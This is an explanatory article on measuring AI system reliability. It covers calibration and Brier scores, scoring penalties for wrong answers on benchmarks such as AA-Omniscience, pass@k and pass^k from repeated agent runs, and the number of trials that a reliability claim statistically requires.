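They should be calibrated, meaning that stated confidence agrees with the actual rate of being right. If a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. To measure calibration error, the evaluator sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

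Calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total number of answers.

Confidence figures should also discriminate, which *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes as ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

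The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a system whose stated confidence is always 50% scores 0.25. A system's expected score is best when its stated confidence equals its true chance of being right.

Suppose three more systems each answer 100 questions and get 60 right.

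| | System C | System D | System E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 60% on all 100 questions | 90% on 60 questions, 15% on 40 | 99% on 60 questions, 80% on 40 |
| Right answers | 60 of 100 | 54 of the 60, 6 of the 40 | 54 of the 60, 6 of the 40 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.314 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Brier score | 0.240 | 0.105 | 0.279 |
| Score at L = 3, answering above 75% confidence | 0 | 36 | −60 |

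System C is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures don't separate its right answers from its wrong ones at all, so they don't help a user decide which answers to check. At a penalty of 3, it has to abstain on every question. System D has the same accuracy and calibration error, but its confidence figures identify the 40 doubtful answers, so it can leave them out.

System E ranks its answers exactly as well as D does but is far too confident, so it answers everything and loses 60 points. E is easier to fix than C, because an evaluator who has seen enough of E's answers can treat "99%" as 90% and "80%" as 15%, which turns E into D. No such adjustment can help C, because all its answers have the same confidence.

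Recalibration may not carry over to new questions. Moon adjusted models' confidence using one set of trivia questions, then applied the same adjustment to a different set. At a threshold of 75%, the adjusted confidence gave worse results than simply offering the models the option to abstain. Evaluators should therefore recalibrate on questions like those the system will face in use.

The Brier score is closely related to the penalty rule. Suppose a system answers whenever its confidence is above the threshold, and a right answer earns 1 − t while a wrong one costs t. Averaged over every threshold from 0 to 100%, its score per question is

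(accuracy − Brier score) / 2

where accuracy is the share it would get right if it answered everything. This gives 0.18 for C, about 0.25 for D and 0.16 for E. An evaluator who doesn't know which penalty users would choose can therefore use the Brier score to compare systems of equal accuracy.

Calibration error alone shouldn't be used to measure hallucination. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a system that is always wrong has no calibration error if it always reports 0% confidence. If its answers were always right, reporting 0% confidence would give it the worst possible calibration error, even though it never hallucinated.

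Models' stated confidence can be very poorly calibrated on hard questions. Wang and colleagues tested their ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, and found calibration errors between 0.47 and 0.85. Gemini 3 Flash reported an average confidence of 89% and had a calibration error of 0.50. Applying the threshold from outside the model raised every model's score at high penalties, but all ten still scored below zero because they had reported enough confidence in too many wrong answers for those answers to pass the threshold.

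### Results on AA-Omniscience

The best-known current test that penalises errors is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without search tools. The main score is

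100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

Abstentions and partly correct answers earn nothing, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. The rubric isn't fully open, because the prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer but not by how much.

In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%. But GPT-5 gave a wrong answer on 81% of the questions it did not get right, and Grok 4 did so on 64%.

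Scores have since risen a long way. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, with 3,000 questions. It had removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on the new version than on the old one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gave these leaders on 1 November 2026:

| Measure | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% |
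| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. These two models are a real example of Systems A and B. Fable leads by nine points with no penalty for wrong answers and trails by eight with a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 3, the same answers would give Gemini about 45 points and Fable about 2, although either model might abstain more if the prompt stated that penalty.

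Artificial Analysis calculates its hallucination rate by dividing wrong answers by all the questions a model didn't get right, including partly correct answers and abstentions. A model that got 99 questions right and one wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%, while a model that abstained on everything would have a rate of zero. The share of all questions, or of answered questions, that a model gets wrong is a better measure of how often it will mislead someone.

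Penalties also magnify the effect of mistakes in the answer key. On an ordinary test, a system that answers correctly loses one point if the key is wrong. With a three-point penalty for wrong answers, it loses four points, the one it earned plus the penalty. AA-Omniscience uses AI models to write its questions and grade the answers, and Artificial Analysis revised ambiguous and faulty questions for version 1.1. Some errors probably remain, and they lower scores most for the systems that answer the most questions correctly.

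### Who sets the penalty

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the job. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. A buyer can often estimate the penalty. If a correct automatic decision about a refund saves a shop $3 of staff time and a wrong one costs $57, the penalty is 57/3, or 19. The assistant should decide a case only when it is more than 95% likely to be right, and pass the others to a person.

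The makers of a public benchmark can't know how serious a wrong answer would be for every buyer, and any single penalty they choose will favour some systems over others. Instead, they can publish results for several penalties, or publish the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions so that anyone can calculate a score. One penalty can't suit every kind of error, so serious failures still need separate limits, as in the refund assistant's target.

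### Abstaining too much

A system that abstains on everything scores zero, which would have placed it fourth in the first AA-Omniscience ranking. Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty. But if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a system that is wrong more often than right is worse than no system, and the score is correct. The score does not measure whether a system is useful enough to buy. The shop that lets its assistant pass on only 5% of requests would reject System B, which abstains on 45% of questions, whatever its net score.

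Evaluators should therefore report coverage, the share of questions a system answers, as well as its accuracy on those questions. They can also compare systems at the same coverage, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* does. System B answered 55 questions and got 50 right. If 52 of System A's 55 most confident answers are right, A is the better choice for a buyer who can set a confidence threshold, even though it looked much worse when it answered everything.

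### Confidence stated only for the test

Kalai and colleagues accept that people rarely mention a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt describes a scoring rule and keep guessing otherwise. Their results show some difference of this kind. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.18 when the prompt stated the rule and 0.05 when it didn't. Grok 4 scored 0.22 with the rule and 0.02 without it.

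An evaluator should also test ordinary prompts, applying the same penalty without announcing it, to see how a system behaves when nobody has asked it for a percentage. People often express doubt in words, such as "I would guess", so the evaluator has to decide how much confidence those words convey, perhaps by asking a sample of users. In a long answer, the evaluator can apply the penalty to each false claim. For an agent, confidence in the whole task often matters most, and Rabanser and colleagues include it in their measure of predictability.

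### How far leaderboards have changed

Some leaderboards have begun to penalise errors. Artificial Analysis combines several tests into its Intelligence Index. For version 4.0, it dropped three established benchmarks, including the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, and added others, including AA-Omniscience, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index in version 5.0.1. Accuracy counts for 10%, and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 100%, counts for 5%. With these weights, System A would earn 6 points for accuracy and none for avoiding hallucination, while System B would earn 5 and 4.5. System B would therefore score higher, 9.5 to 6, even though System A is more accurate.

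In most of the index, a failed attempt still scores no lower than no attempt. HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam that makes up 10% of the index, asks models for a confidence score, but the index counts only whether the answer is right. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that makes up another 15%, lets agents abandon a task they consider impossible but instructs them not to do so "to escape difficulty".

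## Testing repeated runs and changed conditions

Most agent benchmarks report one score from a single run. But a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same system may handle a refund correctly on one attempt and get it wrong on the next. To find out whether a system does a task correctly every time, an evaluator has to run the task repeatedly, first unchanged and then with changes that shouldn't affect the result, such as different wording or a tool that stops responding.

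### Counting successes over several attempts

Evaluators summarise repeated runs with two similarly named measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, while pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Both equal ordinary accuracy when k is 1. As k grows, pass@k tends to rise and pass^k to fall, so neither score means much without the value of k.

To estimate them, the evaluator runs a task n times, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. The estimates are

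pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction in the first formula is the share of those choices that contain only failures, and the fraction in the second is the share that contain only successes. The evaluator then averages the results over all the tasks.

Suppose the refund assistant handles the same request eight times and succeeds six times. Only two runs failed, so any four runs must include a success, and pass@4 is 1. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, and 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21.

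| Successes in 8 runs | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single failure in eight runs halves pass^4 and leaves pass@4 untouched.

Raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average, because lucky results inflate the estimate more than unlucky ones reduce it. For six successes in eight runs and k = 4, it gives 0.32 instead of 0.21. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran 507 business tasks 20 times each, used an estimate of this type. It puts GPT-5.2's pass^20 at 11.75%, although the model succeeded on all 20 runs for only 44 tasks, or 8.7%. The difference comes from tasks on which the model succeeded in some but not all runs. A task with 19 successes, for example, adds 0.36 of a task to the total.

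RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* traces the pass@k formula to the paper on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. Pass@k suits programmers who can try several programs and keep one that works. The score depends on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are. A higher temperature can lower pass@1 and raise pass@100, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a good one.

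Pass^k comes from τ-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2024. In each of its 165 customer-service tasks, the agent must follow a written policy. A language model plays the customer, so the conversation varies from run to run even though the request stays the same. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%.

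### Two systems that are right 90% of the time

Suppose two systems each average a 90% success rate on the same 100 tasks. System F always solves 90 of the tasks and always fails the other ten. System G has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task.

| | System F | System G |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| pass@4 | 90% | 99.99% |
| pass^4 | 90% | 66% |

System F is usually easier to deploy because its failures are predictable. If they are all orders paid for with gift cards, for example, the shop can send those to a person. This advantage disappears if the shop can't tell which new requests resemble the ten F failed. F also fails the same people every time. It would refuse a customer with a gift card however often they asked, while G would probably handle the request correctly on the second attempt.

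System G is the better choice when its output can be checked easily and reliably. A programmer with good tests can run G up to four times, keep the first program that passes, and almost always end up with a working one. Taking the majority answer from three runs would raise G's accuracy to 97.2%, at three times the cost. Neither method helps F. Both methods work only on drafts, because running an agent again doesn't undo an action such as paying the wrong person.

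Both systems fail a tenth of customers, because each customer makes a request only once. A pass^4 of 66% therefore doesn't mean that a third of customers get a wrong result. Pass^k is more useful for judging whether a past success is good evidence that the system will succeed at the same task again.

### Humanity's First Exam

When a model fails a hard task, it can be unclear whether it is inconsistent or lacks the ability. On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind released a test that mostly removes this doubt by using easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts that require no expert knowledge. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

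The prompts form 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has one original question and three variants that change its wording, objects or layout. The main score, family pass^4, is the share of families in which a model answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, so passing a family requires 16 correct answers.

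Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, and all five scored 100% on family pass@4, which credits occasional success. On family pass^4, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon. One of the other models scored only 18.6%.

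The winning score means that the best model fails about one family in 13, and a family fails if any of its 16 answers is wrong. The chance that a given answer is wrong is much lower, between 2% and 4% for the top five models. The same article mistakenly applies the one-in-13 figure to individual easy questions.

The scores also show that mistakes cluster. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would pass about 61% of the families (0.97¹⁶). The top five passed far more than that, so they must be almost perfect on most families and weak on a few. In that respect they are more like System F than System G.

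Errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. These included misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Pictures appeared in 316 of the 544 prompts, or 58%, so the models were at least about twice as likely to go wrong on a prompt with a picture as on one without. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. A buyer whose task involves only text can therefore expect fewer errors than the overall score suggests.

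These scores are not everyday failure rates, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models had already got wrong. They tried each candidate question four times on five models and kept it only if at least one model failed at least once. They also wanted failures that would look absurd to an ordinary person. A test built this way is good at finding weaknesses.

The selection may also have affected the ranking. The panel contained two Google models, two Anthropic models and one OpenAI model, so the exam was less likely to test weaknesses peculiar to OpenAI's models. The published scores don't show how much this matters.

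Requiring 16 right answers is demanding for people too. If people made mistakes independently at the rates METR mentions for trivial tasks, they would pass between 85% and 92% of the families, about the same as the top five models. The models make more mistakes per answer than people would at those rates, but the models' mistakes are concentrated in fewer families.

Google keeps 432 of the prompts private so that developers can't train on them. It is also running a public competition until 15 December to find new questions that models fail. Models taking the exam give one answer at a time and use no tools, so it can't measure how consistently an agent completes a job with many steps.

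### Rephrasing requests and breaking tools

Rabanser and colleagues also changed the conditions in which agents worked. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The second benchmark was τ-bench, and they used only its 26 airline tasks without known faults.

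Each agent went through several kinds of trial:

- It attempted every task five times under the same conditions.
- It attempted five paraphrases of each task, which GPT-4o had written. "End my plan", for example, might replace "cancel my subscription".
- It worked with tools that failed 20% of the time, through faults such as time-outs and rejected logins.
- It worked with tools that returned the same information in a different form, such as a new date format or a different order of fields.

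After each task, the agent also had to state how confident it was that it had succeeded, and a language model checked its log for broken rules. Where the models allowed it, the researchers set the temperature to zero. Even then, repeated runs can differ, because small differences in how busy servers carry out the arithmetic can change a word, which can change everything after it.

The main measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

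| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Average of (2p̂ − 1)² over the tasks, where p̂ is the success rate on a task |
| Consistency of steps | 1 minus the average difference between pairs of runs, in which actions the agent took and in what order |
| Consistency of cost | e^−v, where v is the average ratio of the standard deviation to the mean for time, money and other resources |
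| Robustness | Accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | 1 minus the Brier score |
| Safety | 1 minus the chance of breaking a rule times the average severity when that happens |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety, and the safety formula illustrates why. An agent that commits a maximum-severity violation on one task in 100 gets a safety score of 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor violation, with a severity of 0.25, on four tasks in 100.

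An agent that always fails gets full marks for outcome consistency, because (2 × 0 − 1)² is 1. If it also takes the same steps each time and correctly reports 0% confidence, it gets full marks for consistency of steps and for predictability. The gap between pass@k and pass^k also can't distinguish an agent that always fails from one that always succeeds. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash failed every attempt at one group of 18 tasks, so its pass@3 and pass^3 were both zero and there was no gap. Pass^k by itself avoids this problem, because an agent that always fails scores zero.

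A large improvement in accuracy may not change outcome consistency. If an agent's success rate on every task rose from 10% to 90%, its outcome consistency would stay at 0.64, while its pass^4 would rise from almost zero to 66%.

Five runs also make agents look a little more consistent than they are. The expected score on a task with a true success rate of p and K runs is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p) / K

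With five runs, an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of 0. More runs would shrink this error.

### Small gains over two years

Reliability improved slightly but unevenly over 24 months of model releases. Gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, perhaps because τ-bench's customer service tasks follow a fixed policy, which leaves an agent fewer ways to vary. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, a public dashboard of the results, warns that an agent with a good reliability profile on one type of task may have a poor one on another.

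Some parts of reliability improved much more than others. Newer models estimated their own chances of success more accurately on average and broke fewer rules, but outcome consistency stayed low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between attempts. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench.

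In the trials with changed conditions, most agents coped well with failing tools and rearranged data, but surprisingly, many did worse when someone rephrased the request. This weakness is more serious because a shop can control its own software far more easily than how customers write. The trials covered only the faults the researchers injected, though, and an agent that copes with a time-out may still fail when a tool returns a plausible wrong answer.

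The small gain in the overall score needs careful interpretation because consistent success makes up only a ninth of that score, the same share as steady costs. The score also counts whether an agent takes its steps in a consistent sequence, but a customer who gets the right refund won't care whether the agent looked up the purchase before or after the policy. Outcome consistency was low when measured separately, which is stronger evidence, although even that measure may not reflect progress on tasks that agents used to fail every time.

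### Is reliability just capability?

Separate reliability tests are useful as long as models make mistakes, because two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as Systems F and G do. Perfect accuracy would make the tests unnecessary, since a system that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but say that today's models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder ones.

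The reply about harder benchmarks doesn't help a shop much, because handling refunds doesn't get harder every year. On a fixed task, high enough average accuracy does guarantee high consistency. If accuracy is a, pass^k is at least 1 − k(1 − a), so a system with 99.9% accuracy must have a pass^4 of at least 99.6%. But *Humanity's First Exam* shows that the gap between average accuracy and consistency hasn't closed, even on questions within the best models' ability. A shop that tolerates one wrong payment in 10,000 requests can't assume that a model is accurate enough without measuring it.

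Another objection is that variation can be good. Someone who asks for ten ideas for a party doesn't want the same ten every time, and an agent that tries different routes may get past an unexpected obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and say that evaluators can reweight or leave out any measure that conflicts with the system's purpose. A refund assistant could be allowed to vary its greeting and the order of its checks but required to pay the same amount on every run. Before seeing any results, the evaluator should decide which parts must stay the same, because otherwise almost any inconsistency could be excused as creativity.

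### Newer results from repeated runs

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on everyday jobs such as choosing a restaurant that suits a whole group. They derived 100 tasks from about 10 million requests to personal AI assistants and gave each agent a workspace with a median of 188 files, some of them out of date. They ran twelve models in five harnesses, the software that lets a model read files and take actions, at three levels of reasoning effort. Each combination attempted every task three times. One model did not run in one harness, which left 53,100 runs.

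| Test and model | One attempt | At least one success | Success every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ShellBench*, average of all models (3 attempts) | 44.4% | 61.2% | 28.2% |
| *ShellBench*, GPT-6 Astra (3 attempts) | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-5.2 (20 attempts) | 46.3% | 84.8% | 11.75% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra imply that it succeeded on every run in 48.8% of cases, failed on every run in 24.9%, and had mixed results in the remaining 26.3%. In the mixed cases, a second attempt might give a different result.

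Some of that inconsistency may come from the grading. GPT-6.1 Sol judged 90 of the 100 tasks. When Koc and colleagues had it judge 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, it gave six of them both a pass and a fail. An inconsistent judge makes an agent look less consistent than it is, lowering pass^k and raising pass@k. Evaluators who use a model judge should therefore rerun the judge on the same output as well as rerunning the task.

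The grading was also strict, since a run passed only if it met every criterion. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 runs chose the right venue, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they didn't name the files they had relied on. Whether that omission counts as unreliability depends on what the user needs. Someone booking a table would probably be satisfied, but someone who has to justify the choice to guests might not be.

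Changing the harness made little difference on average, with the five harness means between 42.9% and 45.2%. But it mattered a lot for some models. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, passed 61.4% of runs overall but 53.2% in Claude Code. More reasoning effort usually helped, but Gemini 4 Carbon's score fell by 4.1 points between its lowest and highest effort settings. Results from another harness may not carry over, so a buyer should test a model in the harness and at the effort setting they will use.

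Repeated runs can also reverse a ranking. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of tasks at least once in 20 attempts, more than any other model, but its pass^20 was 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average accuracy but second on pass^20, with 46.9%, just behind Claude Opus 5. The estimation method probably makes these pass^20 figures a little high, but that can't explain the gap of nearly 30 points between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.

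A steady leaderboard score is weak evidence that a system will perform a particular task consistently, because individual results can change while the average stays almost the same. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran one mid-range model five times on 32 combinations of task and simulated user. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of just 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but the model's work passed the formal checks all five times in only 15 of the 32 cases. It failed every time in one case and had mixed results in the other 16. Similarly, in *Accelerate Bench* (2026), agents' overall scores varied by 0.6 to 3.9 points between rounds, while their results on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average.

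### Planning the runs

For the refund assistant, an evaluator might start with 200 realistic requests, write three rewordings of each, and run all 800 versions five times. Every run has to start from a fresh copy of the order database, because otherwise the first run might pay the refund and the second would correctly refuse to pay it again. Spreading the runs over several days also helps, because runs made within the same minute may share the same server conditions.

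A person should check that each rewording still means the same thing. If a paraphrase turns "I returned the shoes" into "I want to return the shoes", the assistant is right to change its answer. The evaluator should also include changes that call for a different result, such as moving the purchase date back so that the refund deadline has passed. An assistant that approved every refund would answer all the rewordings consistently but fail these cases.

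Changing the numbers in a problem can reveal faults that rewording it doesn't. Kim, Gu and colleagues varied the details in school mathematics problems and found that capable models' failures were systematic, not random. An earlier model, for example, had trouble when the number of buses was prime. If the refund assistant fails on one order for $1,049.99, the evaluator should try other amounts over $1,000 before dismissing the failure as bad luck.

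Tool failures in a test should also have realistic consequences. Suppose a payment service times out after sending a customer money. An assistant that simply tries again would pay the customer twice. A test that only checks whether the assistant recovered from the error would count this as a success, so the evaluator has to look at the final payment records.

Average accuracy across rewordings can hide requests that work in one wording and fail in another. If rewording breaks ten requests that used to work and fixes ten that didn't, average accuracy and the robustness ratio stay the same. A family score like the one in *Humanity's First Exam* would count all twenty requests as failures, because an assistant passes only if it handles every version of a request.

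The evaluator also needs to know how much results vary when the same test is repeated unchanged. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares unchanged reruns with matched changes to the prompt. If the assistant's score moves by three points between identical rounds, a three-point drop on reworded requests is not good evidence that the new wording caused the drop.

All the runs should count towards the result. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that the best of four runs scored higher than the average of the four in all 76 combinations of model and harness it examined. The best run will always beat the average unless all four score the same, but the difference can be large. For one agent on a set of coding tasks, it was 19.4 points, so a developer who published only the best run would make that agent look much better than it usually is.

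*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before the runs and reporting each measure separately. The shop might require that the assistant handle every version of a request correctly in at least 95% of families, and that it never pay a customer twice in any run. An assistant that passes 99% of families but pays one customer twice would still fail.

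## Working out how many trials a reliability claim needs

If the refund assistant handles 1,000 test requests without a wrong payment, the shop can't conclude that it meets the limit of one in 10,000. An assistant that made wrong payments at ten times that rate would still have a 37% chance of passing the same test without an error. A finite test can show only that the failure rate is probably below some bound, not that the system never fails. The number of trials determines how low that bound can be.

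### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5% for some value of p, a clean test is good evidence against that value. The highest failure rate that the evaluator can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

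p ≈ 3/n

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 47,400 |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | About 4.7 billion |

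One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the assistant makes a single wrong payment in 30,000 requests, the shop can claim only that the rate is below about one in 6,300.

At 10,000 requests a day, the shop would need three days of clean requests to support its limit on wrong payments. To support its limit on privacy breaches, one in 10 million, it would need 30 million clean requests, which would take more than eight years.

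A good system can easily fail such a test. An assistant that makes wrong payments at half the permitted rate has a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 requests without a wrong payment. To give that assistant about an 80% chance of passing, the shop would need to test it on roughly 195,000 requests and allow up to 12 wrong payments.

The evaluator should choose the number of trials and permitted failures in advance. If a developer tests five versions whose failure rates are all exactly at the limit, there is a 23% chance that at least one will pass. A developer who fixes a fault has to restart the count of trials, because the fix may have introduced a new fault.

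The bound also depends on how many failures the grader catches. If a model judge catches only half of wrong payments, 30,000 requests with none flagged support a bound of about one in 5,000. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Feng and colleagues on correcting for an imperfect judge in this situation.

### Why repeated runs count for less

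The rule of three assumes independent trials, but two runs of the same task tend to have the same result. If the assistant misreads a particular order once, it will probably misread it again. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same task. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would carry the same information about the average success rate.

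For 100 tasks run 30 times each, with a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same task, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7. The 3,000 runs give about as much information as 310 independent trials. Even unlimited runs on those tasks would be equivalent to only 100/0.3, or about 333, independent trials. Running 3,000 different tasks once each would be far more informative.

If none of the 3,000 runs failed, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1% using 310 trials, instead of 0.1% using all 3,000. The 1% bound is still approximate, because ρ can't be estimated from a test without failures. A cautious evaluator would count only the 100 tasks, which gives a bound of 3%.

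Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 tasks run 20 times each. The standard error, a measure of how much an average would vary from one test to another, was 0.073 when they accounted for runs of the same task being related. Treating all 400 runs as independent gave 0.025, which was too small by a factor of 2.93. The 400 runs provided about as much information as 47 independent trials.

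Different questions can be related too. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for this made the standard error for an Anthropic model about three times larger. Miller also calculated that when task success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, running each task twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by a third. Four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

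### Which tasks the error bar covers

Repeated runs help much more if the evaluator wants to know only how a system does on those exact tasks. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call this benchmark accuracy and distinguish it from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. With enough runs, an evaluator can measure benchmark accuracy almost exactly and still be unsure about generalized accuracy. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while it remains unclear whether they differ in generalized accuracy.

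The report recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each system's ability and each question's difficulty together. In tests on 22 language models, this method often gave narrower error bars than simpler methods. It does so by relying on more assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check.

NIST separated variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. Models averaged about 83% on both a set of table problems and a set of logic problems, but NIST found that their results varied less between runs of the same table question. An evaluator would therefore learn less from rerunning a table question than from rerunning a logic question.

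Error bars are still often missing or too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models produce standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half the size it should be, a 95% confidence interval will contain the true value only about 67% of the time. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) can now correct for this.

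### Comparing two systems

Telling two good systems apart takes many trials. If their success rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of independent trials each system needs is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists (5% significance), and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). The formula gives about 2,300 trials per system for success rates of 98% and 99%, and about 235,000 for failure rates of one in 5,000 and one in 10,000.

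Small benchmarks can detect only large differences between systems. If two systems with success rates of about 70% each run τ-bench's 50 airline tasks once, their rates would have to differ by roughly 25 percentage points to meet the same standard.

Giving both systems the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because the evaluator can compare results task by task and remove some of the variation caused by difficulty. If the results of the 98% and 99% systems have a correlation of 0.5, about 1,200 shared tasks are enough. Miller calls this paired comparison a "free" improvement and recommends reporting the difference between two systems with its own error bar.

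Testing agents on more tasks won't resolve every comparison between them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends splitting the variation in results into components, such as differences between agents, differences between tasks, and differences in how particular agents handle particular tasks. An agent that appears better overall may just be better suited to the tasks in the sample.

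Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied this kind of analysis to 22 agent benchmarks. They measured ranking reliability as the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences, with 1 being perfect. Rankings of complete systems scored 0.94 to 0.99, but rankings of the underlying models scored only 0.15 to 0.84, because a model's position often depended on the harness. With so few harnesses tested, adding any number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.1. This problem matters less to a shop choosing between finished assistants, since it is comparing complete systems.

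The components can themselves be uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated the reliability of a combined safety score at 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. This interval is too wide to tell whether the score is useless or very good.

### The limits of testing for extreme reliability

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

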